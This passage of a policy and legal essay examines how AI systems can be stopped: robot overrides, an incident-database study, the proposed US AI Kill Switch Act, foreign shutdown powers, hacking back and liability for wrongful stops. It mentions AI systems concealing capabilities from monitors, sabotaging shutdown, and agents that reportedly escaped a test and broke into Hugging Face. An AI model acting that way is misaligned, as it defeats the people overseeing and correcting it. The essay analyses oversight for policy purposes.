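Gradual slowing also suits machines run by AI. A driverless car is in one respect easier to stop than a stolen one, because its software can find a place to pull over, while a thief would keep driving. But pulling over is not always safe. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Someone who could see the scene would have left the car where it was, so OnStar's rule that a person watching the vehicle should confirm a stop is worth keeping.

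Designers also have to choose what a machine does when the link fails. If it keeps going, an attacker can defeat the override by blocking the signal, but if it stops, an ordinary network fault can strand every machine at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stood still at junctions with dead traffic lights, partly because the cars were sending remote staff more requests for confirmation than they could answer promptly. A delivery robot on a pavement can usually stop safely when it loses contact, but a car on a motorway should get out of the traffic first.

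Keeping the override separate from the AI model also helps. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose a software layer that checks each action before a robot takes it, monitors the robot as it moves, and lets a person take over. In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, robots always continued unsafely without the layer, and still did so 22.2% of the time with it. Checking an action beforehand was therefore much more reliable than interrupting one already under way. Qin and colleagues also point out that some physical actions, such as dropping an object or hitting someone, can't be undone.

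Most of these methods work only if the controller leaves them in place. A person who owns a robot and runs a downloaded model on it can disconnect the network, delete the map of forbidden areas and remove the supervising software. Remote slowdown would then be impossible, and the manufacturer might not know anything was wrong. An expiring licence, like those proposed for chips, would work offline only if the motors' own hardware checked it and the owner could not replace that hardware.

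Bystanders can sometimes stop an offline robot by hand. Factory robots have emergency buttons that cut power to the motors without relying on the robot's software or a network. A button on a mobile robot could do the same, although a malicious owner could disconnect it, and few people would want to approach a robot that was attacking someone. Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A wheeled robot normally stops on level ground, but a two-legged one may fall over, along with whatever it is carrying.

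## Laws that let an authority order a stop

Most of the stops described so far depend on a company choosing to act. If a host ignores a victim's report, or a data centre won't disconnect a paying tenant, an authority needs the legal power to order it to act. Few AI laws provide this power. Perez surveyed forty instruments, including statutes, executive orders, technical standards and companies' safety frameworks, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything.

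The seven laws are the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and California's AI Transparency Act. The Californian law is a marginal case, because it requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The other four act on a service or its use. None of the forty instruments covers the servers an agent runs on, their chips or their power supply.

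Perez left out measures against a single user because they leave the system running for everyone else. That suits his question, which is how to stop an AI system, but a narrow stop is usually the best response to misuse. China's 2023 measures on generative AI let a provider warn, restrict, suspend or cut off a user who uses the service for unlawful purposes. A technical document from 2024 adds a fixed trigger, which suspends a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Such a rule is easy to apply, but a count of forbidden prompts is poor evidence of serious harm, since a security tester could also enter five in a day. Perez regards the Chinese rules as designed to control information, so much of what they stop would not be malicious misuse as defined here.

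### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To see what happens in practice, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took 1,480 incidents from between 2003 and 2026, developed his categories on 80 of them, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400 using the same summaries and news reports. He resolved disagreements between the models by rules he had fixed before applying them, and decided the hardest cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

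In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system before the harm had fully occurred. A later apology, lawsuit or withdrawal did not count as a stop. Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as the system's developer decided on 76, agencies or other officials ordered 58, courts ordered 41, platforms or cloud providers made 34, and automatic cut-offs made 32. Public authorities therefore accounted for about 41% of the stops, but they stopped only 8% of the harmful systems.

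For the incidents without a stop, Perez asked whether one had been possible. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, either the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or compel their use, or nobody had built the means.

| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
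| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Autonomy made a similar difference. Legal authority was the missing element in 87% of the cases involving ordinary tools, but in only 14% of those involving agents. A new power to order stops might therefore help against fraud or fabricated images, but orders to stop robots and agents could be impossible to carry out unless the law also requires companies to build in a way to stop them.

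These shares depend heavily on one rule. Perez instructed the models to classify harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, and that a reader who gives this more weight would call many of the cases technical. If all 249 were reclassified as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to about 41%.

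The models were also unreliable coders. In 80% of incidents they agreed on what had stopped the system, and in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Some of that agreement is due to chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.32 on feasibility. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so two models can make the same mistake.

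The finding that most reported harms went unstopped is more reliable. The figure was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically. But the study can't show how often misuse goes unstopped, because a catalogue of things that went wrong will rarely include an account that a host bans before anyone is hurt. Perez's breakdowns also don't separate deliberate misuse from accidents, so a Tesla crash counts the same as a deepfake fraud.

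### The AI Kill Switch Act: who is covered

No American AI law lets a public authority halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. Perez points out that neither law gives the office that receives the reports the power to intervene. The order against Fable 5 in June 2026 relied on export controls.

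The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would let an authority order that an AI system be stopped. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill went to a subcommittee and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The bill covers a company that operates a sufficiently large AI system or a product built on one, offers it to others through a hosted service or programming interface, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system is large enough if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current cloud prices. The biggest hosts would clearly qualify, but a small company selling access to a powerful open-weight model would earn too little. The bill also wouldn't cover a criminal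 running a downloaded model at home, who has no customers and no revenue from it. A data-centre operator that only rents out machines probably doesn't "operate" an AI system. The bill therefore doesn't cover most of the places where a banned user would go.

The cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper. A model that took $150 million of computing to develop would fall below the threshold if cloud prices halved. The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct this when updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, which the bill requires every year. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would also determine which incidents count. The bill does not give the agency that power, so officials could not extend the list of incidents to cover misuse.

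### What companies would have to be able to do

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a covered company would have to maintain the ability to stop its model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Suspension matters most for misuse, and would have to be possible for anyone whom the company *or the Secretary* identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service.

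Large hosts can already do this. The clause does not require them to, and it does not expressly let the Secretary demand it. But a company that receives a list of suspicious accounts from the government may not feel free to ignore it. If it closed those accounts voluntarily, there would be no official order to challenge.

The company would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. The text requires a report only after an incident, although Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, summarises this as a duty to report whenever a company uses one of the four abilities. Under the firm's reading, a host that bans millions of accounts would have to file far more reports.

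In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graduated response, ranging from slowing a system or disabling one capability to suspending it, shutting it down or moving its users to a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill does not require the final rules to include any of this. The rules are due within 90 days of enactment, but the government has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so the rules may be due before the standards are published.

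### The four incidents that permit an order

The Secretary could issue orders to a company only after one of four kinds of incident had occurred. The bill does not mention deliberate misuse by a customer, so the right-hand column of the table is an interpretation of the text.

| Covered incident | Must harm come first? | Could deliberate misuse qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with it | No | Yes, if a person interferes |
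| Conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Yes | Sometimes |
| A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Only if the system itself does the concealing |
| Loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | Rarely |

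The bill does not count events during red-teaming (simulated attacks meant to reveal flaws) or "other structured testing". It is unclear whether this exception covers the incident that made the bill topical, in which OpenAI agents escaped during an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which suggests that the exception ended when the agents escaped, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, which may explain the ambiguity.

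Suppose the Secretary had wanted to stop the extortionist who used Claude Code. Anthropic did not intend the extortion, so it could have counted as a harm-based incident, but only once the damage reached $100 million, or about $5.9 million for each of the 17 organisations. The known ransom demands did not exceed six figures. Until the damage reached that threshold, the Secretary could have told Anthropic about the account but not ordered its suspension. If an agent had carried out the same attack against its operator's wishes, the Secretary could have acted before anyone lost money.

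Some difference between the two cases is reasonable, but a trigger that requires ten deaths cannot prevent those deaths. Perez criticises the bill for reacting to a completed incident rather than to imminent harm.

The bill may not cover an operator who *intends* the harm. Suppose a large company builds a product on Anthropic's model and uses it to defraud the public. The bill supports two readings and defines neither "developer" nor "operator". On the first, an incident counts if either the developer or the operator did not intend the harm, so this fraud counts because Anthropic did not intend it. On the second, an incident counts only if neither intended the harm, so this fraud does not count and the operator is exempt. If the company had also developed the model itself, it would be exempt on either reading. The loss-of-control clause would not cover it either, because a system that does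 what its malicious operator wants is under control.

The sabotage clause might avoid this problem because it doesn't require the AI system to be the saboteur. An operator who blocked a lawful shutdown instruction might therefore trigger it. But the Secretary could give that instruction only after a covered incident, so it would first have to come from a court or from an official acting under another law. Congress could fix the problem more simply by replacing "unintended by a developer or operator" with "whether or not anyone intended it", and by allowing an order when serious harm is imminent.

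### Orders, penalties and appeals

The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need a judge's approval. The order would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied with the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means, and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

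Under the AI Kill Switch Act, disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and the chance of a hearing. The smallest company the Act covers would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company earning $30 billion a year takes in about $82 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the penalty for a few days than to shut down. The Secretary could then refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

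A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. An order could therefore stand for a week before the request was decided. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and no expiry date for the order.

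Only the company may petition or seek review under the bill. A customer whose account the Secretary orders closed, or a hospital that relies on a withdrawn model, is entitled at most to a notice. The company has a reason to fight an order that covers the whole model, because it loses revenue, but it has little to gain from appealing an order that covers one small customer and may prefer to please its regulator. Companies are therefore least likely to contest the narrow orders that best suit misuse, and the customer would have to look for a remedy in constitutional or general administrative law.

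### California's proposals

California is moving towards a similar power. On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order that would "advance the creation of an AI kill switch", according to the headline of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order came amid alarm over rogue AI incidents and revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The order asked experts to explore how companies and the state could ensure that somebody could shut down a dangerous model, but it did not itself give anyone the power to stop a system.

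On November 18, California published recommendations that would require companies to maintain independently verified protocols for containing risks and, if necessary, shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that this power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that go wrong. The recommendations would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

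None of this is law yet. Legislators could propose bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

When a company is itself malicious, its refusal to act is a more useful trigger than the one in the federal bill, because it does not depend on what the company intended. But the proposal is about systems that misbehave, and it is unclear whether the state could step in if a host merely declined to ban a customer who was preparing an attack. Shutting down the whole model would also be far too broad a response. The legislature could solve both problems by letting the state order a host to suspend a named account.

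### Europe and Asia

The EU's AI Act divides the power to stop an AI system among several parties, and most of its provisions treat a dangerous system like a dangerous product. Perez points out that no public authority can order anyone to press a high-risk system's stop button. The organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using it *in accordance with the instructions* may be dangerous. That duty does little to stop a fraudster, who isn't following the instructions and would not suspend the system anyway.

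National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, and a recall can include disabling it for those who already have it. However, the authorities may give the company up to 15 working days to comply, which is reasonable for a faulty product but far too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is much stronger than anything in American AI law, but it applies to a model and its developer, so it is an awkward way to deal with one malicious customer.

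Korea's 2020 emergency shutdown provision fits deliberate misuse better. The head of any central government agency may require those who develop, provide or use the technology to shut it down when necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. The provision applies regardless of who intended the harm, and officials can act before anyone dies. It could cover an attack on a hospital, but it would not cover the extortion of an accounting firm.

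The Korean provision is weak in practice because the science minister can recommend, but not require, that companies build in a shutdown function. An agency might therefore order a stop that the company can't carry out. Perez also doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no body was set up to exercise it. Korea's newer AI law took effect in January 2026, more than five years after the power was created. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation, and it mentions the emergency shutdown only once, in a clause that funds research into how to implement it.

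Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any national law he examined. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall. The United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so the proposed power to shut down data centres there would be new to British AI law.

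| Law or proposal | Who may order a stop | Trigger | What the order can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | US Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident that has already occurred | An account, a pattern of use or a whole system | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | State officials | An emergency in which a company refuses to act | A model | Proposed November 2026 |
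| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission judges it necessary | A general-purpose model's availability | Power available since August 2026 |
| Korea's informatization law | Head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The technology or a service based on it | In force since 2020 |
| Vietnam's AI law | State agencies | A serious incident | A system | In force since March 2026 |
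| China's generative AI rules | Regulators | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | A service | In force since August 2023 |

### Whether a standing power is worth having

In an emergency, a government without a suitable power may use whatever law is available, as the United States did with Fable 5. A statute can set the evidence required, the limits of an order and the means of review before anyone knows whose system an official will want to stop. Anthropic contested the June order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

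Voluntary cooperation also fails when a necessary supplier refuses to take part. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in November 2008, antivirus companies, internet providers and the bodies that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant, quoted by Perez, said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". This inability to compel cooperation also helps attackers who need only one careless host.

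Perez proposes an emergency power over the companies that supply computing, host models or connect agents to their tools. An agency could order them to interrupt a specified activity when this was necessary to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons and the conditions for restarting, limit the disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed. "Affected parties", who could include the customers whom the federal bill leaves out, would have access to prompt review. The power would also cover small hosts and data centres, and would apply regardless of the operator's intent.

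The main argument against this power is that officials would seldom know enough to use it well. Perez himself shows that regulators get nearly all their knowledge of AI systems from the companies that run them. A host that knows an account is malicious can close it in minutes without an order. If the host doesn't know, the official probably doesn't either, unless a victim has complained, and the victim could have gone to the host. The power would therefore add little in ordinary cases, but mistaken or politically motivated officials could always use it. It might also go unused when it was needed, since in 340 of the incidents Perez studied, somebody was already able to stop the system and failed to.

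Opponents can also point to existing laws that already allow a fast response. American courts issued emergency orders against two botnets (networks of hijacked computers), Waledac in 2010 and Coreflood in 2011, even though the defendants were unidentified. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 lets people shown in intimate images published without their consent demand removal without going to court, and the platform must comply within 48 hours. A similar law could require hosts to investigate a credible report of an attack and answer it within hours, which would give victims a remedy without giving an official the power to shut a system off.

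Authorities can already use the law against some companies that are themselves at fault, though slowly. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed using photographs collected without proper consent. In 2024 the Commission obtained a court order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had made the required deletions.

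The R Street Institute's *California's AI contradiction* quotes Newsom's 2024 veto message, in which he wanted AI regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science". There is little such evidence for emergency orders against misuse, because governments have hardly ever issued one. But the hosts' own reports show attackers moving to another supplier after a ban, and neither a request nor a lawsuit like those used against botnets will reliably make an unwilling supplier act within hours.

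That supports a power to order one supplier to suspend one account, tenant or connection. The same evidence is a much weaker basis for letting an official shut down a whole model, because bystanders would lose far more. Under the federal bill, however, a finding that a covered incident has occurred would permit either measure, subject only to a general requirement of proportionality. A better statute would require stronger evidence for the broader order. It would also require a judge's approval before that order took effect, unless even a few hours' delay would be disastrous.

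## Legal risks for those who intervene and rights of those who are stopped

Anyone who stops another person's AI system may have to justify doing so in court. Perez found that several AI laws require companies to be able to stop a system but do not settle who is liable for a wrongful stop. Courts would therefore have to apply ordinary law on contracts, computer crime and injury, and the outcome would depend heavily on the source of the intervener's authority.

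A hosting company's contract with a customer, usually its terms of service, normally lets it suspend the account if it suspects misuse. Closing the account is not a break-in, because the company controls the servers. Its main risk is that the customer sues. A data-centre operator is in much the same position towards its tenants. A government needs a statute or a warrant. Either can legalise an act that would otherwise be a crime, such as deleting software from a stranger's computer. A private outsider, such as the victim of an attack or a volunteer researcher, has neither a contract nor a warrant and could go to prison for the same act.

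### Hacking back

If one of the organisations in the extortion case had traced the attack to a rented server, guessed the password and deleted the attacker's software, its staff would probably have committed a federal crime. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (codified in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*), forbids people to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation, or to send a command that intentionally causes damage without authorisation. "Damage" includes any impairment to the availability of a program, so disabling an attacker's software counts. The Act exempts lawfully authorised police and intelligence work, but not victims who are protecting themselves or others. If intentional damage to a computer causes a death, the maximum penalty is life imprisonment, according to Doyle's *Cybercrime*,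 an overview written for Congress.

The server's owner may also be innocent. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) warn in *Cyber Offense* that sophisticated attackers routinely work through other people's hijacked machines. An innocent owner can sue under the Act if the intrusion caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000, a physical injury or interference with someone's medical care. Hugging Face might have damaged OpenAI's systems or those of an uninvolved business if it had struck back before learning whose agents were attacking it.

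British law is similar. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 punishes unauthorised access with up to two years in prison, and unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer with up to ten. A good motive is no defence to either offence. The Act preserves police powers, but as passed it had no exception for people acting in the public interest. Ministers have discussed protecting researchers who look for security flaws, a much smaller change than letting victims disable an attacker's machine.

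Defenders have far more freedom on their own networks. Raghavan and colleagues consider it generally lawful to block an attacker, record the traffic or set up a decoy system. The legal risk rises when a defender's software runs on the attacker's machine, for example when a marked file keeps reporting its location after being stolen. Web-page signals that can halt a malicious agent are probably closer to a decoy, because the agent fetches the page itself. But a signal instructing the agent to delete its controller's files would look much more like an illegal command.

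Supporters of hacking back argue that victims often see an attack before the police do and may know how to stop it. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have given some victims a defence to prosecution, but neither the 2017 nor the 2019 version received a floor vote, according to The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address*. A newer bill, announced in July 2026 in the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, would revive letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships raid enemy ships.

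The US government has since chosen a more controlled approach. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed in August, lets vetted companies break into and disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. Officials must approve each operation in writing, and a company that finds it has hit a computer in the United States must stop and report it. The programme would not let a victim act alone or let anyone target an American extortionist.

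Even approved companies face legal risks. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), finds it unclear whether the exemption for law enforcement covers contractors, and notes that an American contract gives no protection from foreign prosecution. DiMolfetta's *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (2026) reported that protections for participating companies were still unresolved in October.

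### When the FBI changed software on private computers

The closest precedents for a government override of privately owned machines are two FBI operations against malware. Both relied on a 2016 rule of criminal procedure, Rule 41(b)(6)(B). It lets one judge issue a warrant to search computers remotely and "seize or copy" information on them if someone has damaged the computers without authorisation and they are in five or more federal court districts. Previously, the government needed a separate warrant in each district.

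In early 2021, hackers broke into many thousands of email servers that ran Microsoft Exchange and left behind *web shells*, small programs that let them return. Microsoft issued a fix in March. Many owners removed the shells themselves, but hundreds of shells remained in the United States at the end of the month. In its warrant application, published with the Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), the FBI argued that most of the remaining owners could not find the shells or lacked the skill to remove them. Just Security's *We're From the Government, We're Here to Help* suggests that these owners included small businesses, local governments and charities.

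A Texas court gave the FBI 14 days from about April 9 to remove the web shells. Agents connected to each one, entered its password, copied it as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They had tested the command on an FBI server and briefed an outside expert. The warrant did not let them copy anything else or change how the servers worked. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, the operation did not repair the original flaw or remove other malware, so hackers could have broken in again.

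The FBI did not ask the owners first. It applied for permission to delay notifying them for up to 30 days, because a warning might have prompted the hackers to change the shells, but the department announced the operation on April 13. The FBI planned to email owners whose addresses were public and to ask internet providers to contact the rest.

The second operation removed PlugX, malware that a Chinese state-sponsored group used to steal files. French police had gained access to a server that gave instructions to infected computers, and the malware had a built-in command to delete itself. Whenever an infected American computer contacted the server, the FBI and the French police could send that command. The FBI had checked that the command did not affect legitimate files, according to the Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*.

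The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025. It used them to delete malware from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The FBI again notified owners through their internet providers, but it asked the court to delay notice until January 11, 2025. An owner whose computer it cleaned in the first days could therefore have waited more than four months to find out.

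Schwarz, a former cybercrime prosecutor, objects in *The FBI's New Malware Eradication Service Is on Thin Legal Ice* that Rule 41 exists for gathering evidence, not for cleaning computers. He adds that exempting the police from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not authorise them to delete files, and that 22 senators raised concerns about this use of the rule in 2016. He worries that the government might next delete something lawful, such as a film that offends a foreign power.

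Iftimie (2021), in *No Server Left Behind*, replies that the power to seize has never been limited to copying evidence, since police also take drugs away from a crime scene. Iftimie, a former Justice Department official who now works for OpenAI, stresses that a judge approved the Exchange operation and that it touched only the malware. Both points are fair, but the judge heard only the government's side because the server owners did not know about the application. Iftimie contrasts this with the 2011 operation against the Coreflood botnet, in which owners could opt out.

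Later operations have been easier to reverse. In April 2026 the FBI changed settings on hijacked home and office routers in more than 23 states. Owners could undo the changes by pressing the reset button, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*.

These precedents would help the government most if a malicious AI agent had spread to the computers of unsuspecting people. They give much weaker support for overriding a controller on the controller's own machine. Few server owners would want to keep a web shell, but a controller wants the AI system to run and may be using it lawfully. The five-district rule also requires computers that someone has damaged without authorisation, and a victim's machine is more likely to meet that condition than an attacker's. To stop a criminal running a downloaded model at home,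 the police would normally need an ordinary search warrant and access to the machine.

### Claims that a stopped customer can make

The table summarises the relevant American law. A contract claim is usually the best option against a company. Constitutional claims can be brought almost only against governments.

| Claim | Against a company | Against a government | Effect of an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
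| Breach of contract | Strong if the terms did not allow the stop | Rare, since there is usually no contract | Terms often allow immediate suspension |
| Negligence | Weak for lost profits, stronger for physical injury | Possible only where a statute permits the suit | Courts allow for decisions made under pressure |
| Interference with business | Weak against the host, stronger against someone who knowingly made a false report | Federal law bars most such claims | Protecting others may justify the interference |
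| Property taken without compensation | None | Weak for a short stop | Courts often refuse compensation |
| No hearing | None, unless the contract promises one | Strong if the stop is long and review is slow | The hearing may come afterwards |
| Restriction of speech | None under the Constitution | Strong if an order targets lawful speech | A broad order remains open to challenge |

Even the contract claim depends on terms that the host wrote. Perez recounts the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. hiQ won a preliminary order that stopped LinkedIn from blocking it, and an appeals court upheld the order twice. More than five years after the dispute began, a court upheld LinkedIn's contractual ban on such collection, and hiQ accepted a permanent prohibition. A small company that lost its AI supplier could easily go out of business before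 a case like that ended.

Users may have constitutional claims when government officials pressure a company to stop them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech they dislike. If a host closed a political campaigner's account because a regulator had threatened the host, the campaigner could sue the regulator. Proving the threat would be difficult, since neither the host nor the regulator would be eager to reveal it.

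Emergencies weaken the right to a hearing mainly by delaying the hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy poultry that inspectors considered rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld immediate closure orders against dangerous surface mines, partly because the operators could get a prompt review. By this reasoning, a government could suspend a customer's account before a hearing, but could not put off the hearing indefinitely. The AI Kill Switch Act might be open to challenge on this point because its appeal procedure leaves out customers.

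Claims for lost property are harder to win. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese. A customer who lost access to a model for a few hours would have a far weaker case.

A government's order to stop an AI system can also be challenged as too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. Customers who lost access to a whole model because one person misused it could make the same argument, but even if they won, the government might issue a new order with the same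 effect.

### A six-hour suspension

Suppose a company prepares intravenous medicines for hospitals and uses an AI agent on a hosted model to schedule deliveries. A security test the company commissioned sets off the host's misuse detector, and the host suspends the account at 8 a.m. At 9 a.m. the company sends the host the testing contract and warns that hospital deliveries have stopped. The host restores the account at 2 p.m. By then, a patient has missed a dose due at noon and suffered a lasting injury.

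The supplier must first find out who stopped its system. Perez cites two American cases in which people sued shops after escalators stopped suddenly. The courts would not presume that the shops were at fault, partly because any passer-by could have pressed the emergency stop button. Similarly, the host, a cloud company or an official might have stopped the AI system, so the supplier needs access to their records.

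If the host was responsible, its terms probably allowed it to suspend the account on reasonable suspicion, so the 8 a.m. decision may have been lawful even though it was mistaken. Ignoring the 9 a.m. message is harder to defend, but the terms may exclude liability for lost profits. If the supplier pays $10,000 a month, a refund for six hours would be about $82, while it might have lost $400,000 in business.

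The patient would probably sue the hospital first, because it owed the patient a duty of care and should have had a backup. The supplier might also be liable for having no manual way to schedule urgent deliveries. The host's terms do not bind the patient, who never agreed to them, but to win a claim against the host, the patient would have to prove that the host owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the injury. The three hours between the supplier's warning and the missed dose are the best evidence for this claim. The last two hours of the suspension added to the supplier's losses but not to the injury.

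Suppose a jury puts the damages at $2 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the hospital, 30% to the supplier and 20% to the host. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the host owes $400,000. But hosts' contracts often require business customers to reimburse them for third-party claims. The supplier might then have to pay the host's share as well as its own, even though the host made the mistake.

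The outcome changes if someone else caused the suspension. If the government ordered it, the host could argue that it had no choice. The patient could try to sue the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but that law excludes claims over officials' policy judgements, and the government would argue that its emergency order was such a judgement. If a private outsider broke into the supplier's account and disabled the agent, both the supplier and the patient would have much better claims, and the outsider could face prosecution even if the agent really was being misused.

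### Liability for doing nothing

American and English law generally impose no duty to rescue a stranger. Perez describes how, in February 2026, a man's clothing got caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. The riders probably broke no law, but a transport company has a greater duty to its passengers than a bystander does.

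A host supplies the tool and can often see how a customer uses it, so it is not quite a bystander. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may show whether a Canadian court will impose a similar duty on an AI company.

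Hosts can cite *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove supporters of the group behind it. General knowledge that criminals use a service is therefore a weak basis for liability. A host that ignored a victim's report giving the times and addresses of an attack in progress would have a weaker defense. Governments are better protected, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. An agency that had an override and failed to use it would rarely owe damages.

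Hosts' contracts limit what they owe to customers but not what they might owe to injured strangers, which gives them a reason to suspend service too often. In the hospital example, the host could expect to pay the supplier $82 for a mistaken suspension, while ignoring a real attack could cost it millions. A broad duty to act could also encourage hosts to monitor less, so that they could say they did not know about an attack. A duty to investigate specific, credible reports would avoid much of this problem.

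### Immunity for good-faith stops

The usual argument for immunity is that people who must act quickly on incomplete evidence will hesitate if every mistake can lead to a lawsuit. American law already protects some of them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services that restrict material in good faith because they consider it objectionable. It is less clear that this protects a service that suspends an AI agent for its actions, such as scheduling deliveries.

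A company may also claim to act in good faith when it has other motives. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court denied a security company Section 230's protection for blocking software because the company had allegedly blocked a competitor's products to gain an advantage. An AI company that bans a rival for copying its model could face a similar accusation.

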